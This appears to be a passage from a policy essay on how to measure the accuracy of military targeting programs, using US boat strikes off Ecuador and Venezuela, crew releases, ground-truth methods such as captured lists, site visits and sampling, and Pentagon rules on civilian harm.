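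In late August 2026, American forces off Ecuador began taking crews off boats before bombing them. This came close to a test of the military's judgement, because the people it had flagged were alive and went before courts. Common Dreams' *All Fishermen Seized in Trump’s Ecuador Boat Strikes Have Walked Free* (2026) reports that the Americans bombed eight boats and that Ecuador detained nearly 200 men, all of whom have since gone free because courts found little or no evidence of trafficking. The releases came gradually. LatinAmerican Post's *Ecuador Clears Its Fishermen While Washington Leaves Due Process on the Seabed* (2026) reports that a judge freed 28 men in September and a court acquitted 32 in October. Ecuadorinmediato's *Human Rights Watch reporta que 110 pescadores interceptados por Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that by mid-November Human Rights Watch counted 110 of 160 crew members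 free without charge.

The head of Ecuador's armed forces maintains that the boats were "petrol stations at sea" that refuelled the traffickers' speedboats, as Nederr reports in *Juez de Ecuador libera a 28 tripulantes de barcos bombardeados por EEUU*. The best evidence for his claim would have been the fuel and equipment on board, but the Americans sank the boats. The crews' releases are strong evidence that the case against them was weak, but they do not establish what the boats were doing.

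They also do not contradict the Coast Guard's finding that four boats in five carried contraband, because finding contraband on a boat does not prove what each man aboard did, as a prosecutor must. *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (2026), a post on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, quotes *New York Times* reporting that the United States now sends home most of the crews the Coast Guard catches, after the attorney general told prosecutors to stop charging most low-level smugglers. A tester who counted only convictions as correct would score nearly all of these captures as errors.

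The list of 73 strikes may be incomplete. Crew members of two Ecuadorian fishing boats told Human Rights Watch that armed drones attacked them in March 2026, and survivors said that Americans in uniform then detained them. A third boat, the *Fiorella*, disappeared in January, and eight of its crew are still missing. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that no evidence had surfaced linking any of the three crews to trafficking. *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (Finley, 2026) reports that a group of Ecuadorian fishermen sued the administration in November, saying that the military had mistaken them for smugglers. If American forces carried out these attacks, the official record omits some of the cases most likely to be errors.

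Finding drugs would not settle whether the dead were fighters either. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the crews are unlawful combatants. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes amount to murder as a crime against humanity. In Saul's view, crews carrying cocaine are still civilians. Researchers can use the Coast Guard's figures to test whether the military recognises smugglers, but not whether smugglers belong to a class it may lawfully attack.

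### Where better ground truth could come from

Capture is the most direct source of labels, because interrogators can question a prisoner, check the story and change their minds. But soldiers can capture people only in places they can reach, and those people may differ from the ones a military attacks from the air. The labels can also be wrong, since a frightened civilian may confess and a fighter may be released for lack of evidence. Capture improves the labels most when investigators also preserve the phone, vehicle or boat.

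A membership list seized from an armed group can provide an unusually independent check, because the group wrote it for its own purposes. If the list names 400 members in a district and a program had already flagged 300 of them, the program missed 25 per cent of the listed members. The test is valid only if the engineers recorded the program's scores before anyone used the list for training. Such lists cover only the people the group chose to record. The records that American troops captured near Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 covered several hundred foreign recruits but not the group's Iraqi members. Lists can also include men who have left or died. Because a man's absence from a list does not prove that he is a civilian, lists are better for measuring misses than false alarms. They can also be hard to authenticate, as with the captured documents behind the Israeli army's database in Gaza.

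Site visits can produce details that no sensor records. Associated Press reporters went to a part of Venezuela from which some of the boats had left, interviewed dozens of people and identified four of the dead. Residents and relatives said the dead men were mostly labourers or fishermen who earned $500 a trip, according to Fortune (2025). That suggests some were smuggling for a small fee but were not cartel members, a distinction the label "narco-terrorist" obscures. *Families of Trinidadian men killed in US boat strike demand accountability* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reports that the families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo deny the two men were smuggling at all, and say in a lawsuit that they were fishermen and farm workers on their way home.

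Investigators who choose their own sites mostly go where they have heard that civilians died. An agency could remove that bias by randomly choosing which strikes to investigate, but it would have to count the ones it could not reach as unknown.

The remaining option is to score people without acting on the scores. Engineers freeze a program, use it to score a population, and lock the results away from the analysts, who work as usual. Months later, the engineers compare the scores with what has since come to light. This avoids killing anyone because of an untested program, and it does not require sparing suspects whom the analysts find by other means.

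Evidence will still emerge mainly about people whom analysts were already watching. Pinterest's sampling method offers a partial solution. The chance of reviewing an item rises with its risk score but never falls to zero, and the engineers give more weight to findings that were less likely to enter the sample. Investigators might examine one in two of the high scorers and one in 50 of the low scorers, and count each fighter they find among the low scorers as 50. If they find only two, the estimate of 100 missed fighters will be very rough, but without sampling the low scorers they would have no estimate. This method requires the government to investigate many people whom it has no reason to suspect, which is a serious intrusion even if none of them ever learns of it.

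### What the rules require

None of the main public rules on weapons and civilian harm appears to require an independent reference standard for deciding who is a fighter, or a separate "unknown" class for the dead.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not specify a test or require states to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review new weapons. A lawyer could ask for a program's false alarm rate, but the rules do not specify how to measure it.

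The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems is more detailed. It calls for rigorous hardware and software checks, realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It aims partly to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as harm to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The Kabul strike arguably would not count, because the operators intended to hit the white Corolla but were wrong about the driver. The directive applies to weapon systems, so a program that only proposes names for officers to approve may also fall outside it.

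The Pentagon's December 2023 instruction on civilian harm directs commands to assess reports of harm and to consider information from outside the military. Under the "more likely than not" standard, assessors either accept or reject each report. They can note that evidence is missing, but people killed whom nobody can identify are not counted separately. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has directed commanders to presume that people are civilians unless information indicates otherwise, but this presumption, like the one in Article 50, applies only to the decision to attack.

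The Pentagon may have amended these texts since 2023, and it has reduced the staff who would apply them. It cut civilian protection teams, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink by about half.

An "unknown" class would be easy to create. The CIA's "other militant" category was nearly one, but the agency counted the people in it as militants. If officials reported the unknown dead separately, anyone could calculate the bounds on precision. For a campaign like the hypothetical one, officials would have to report a precision of 15 to 90 per cent instead of a single reassuring number.

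At least one US agency already measures the quality of its targeting information. GAO reports that the Coast Guard has introduced four new measures of its drug patrols, which together assess, among other things, the quality of the information that leads it to a boat. Rowland's *US won't say how it knows drug-boat strikes are working* reports that Southern Command also has internal metrics for its strikes but will not release them.
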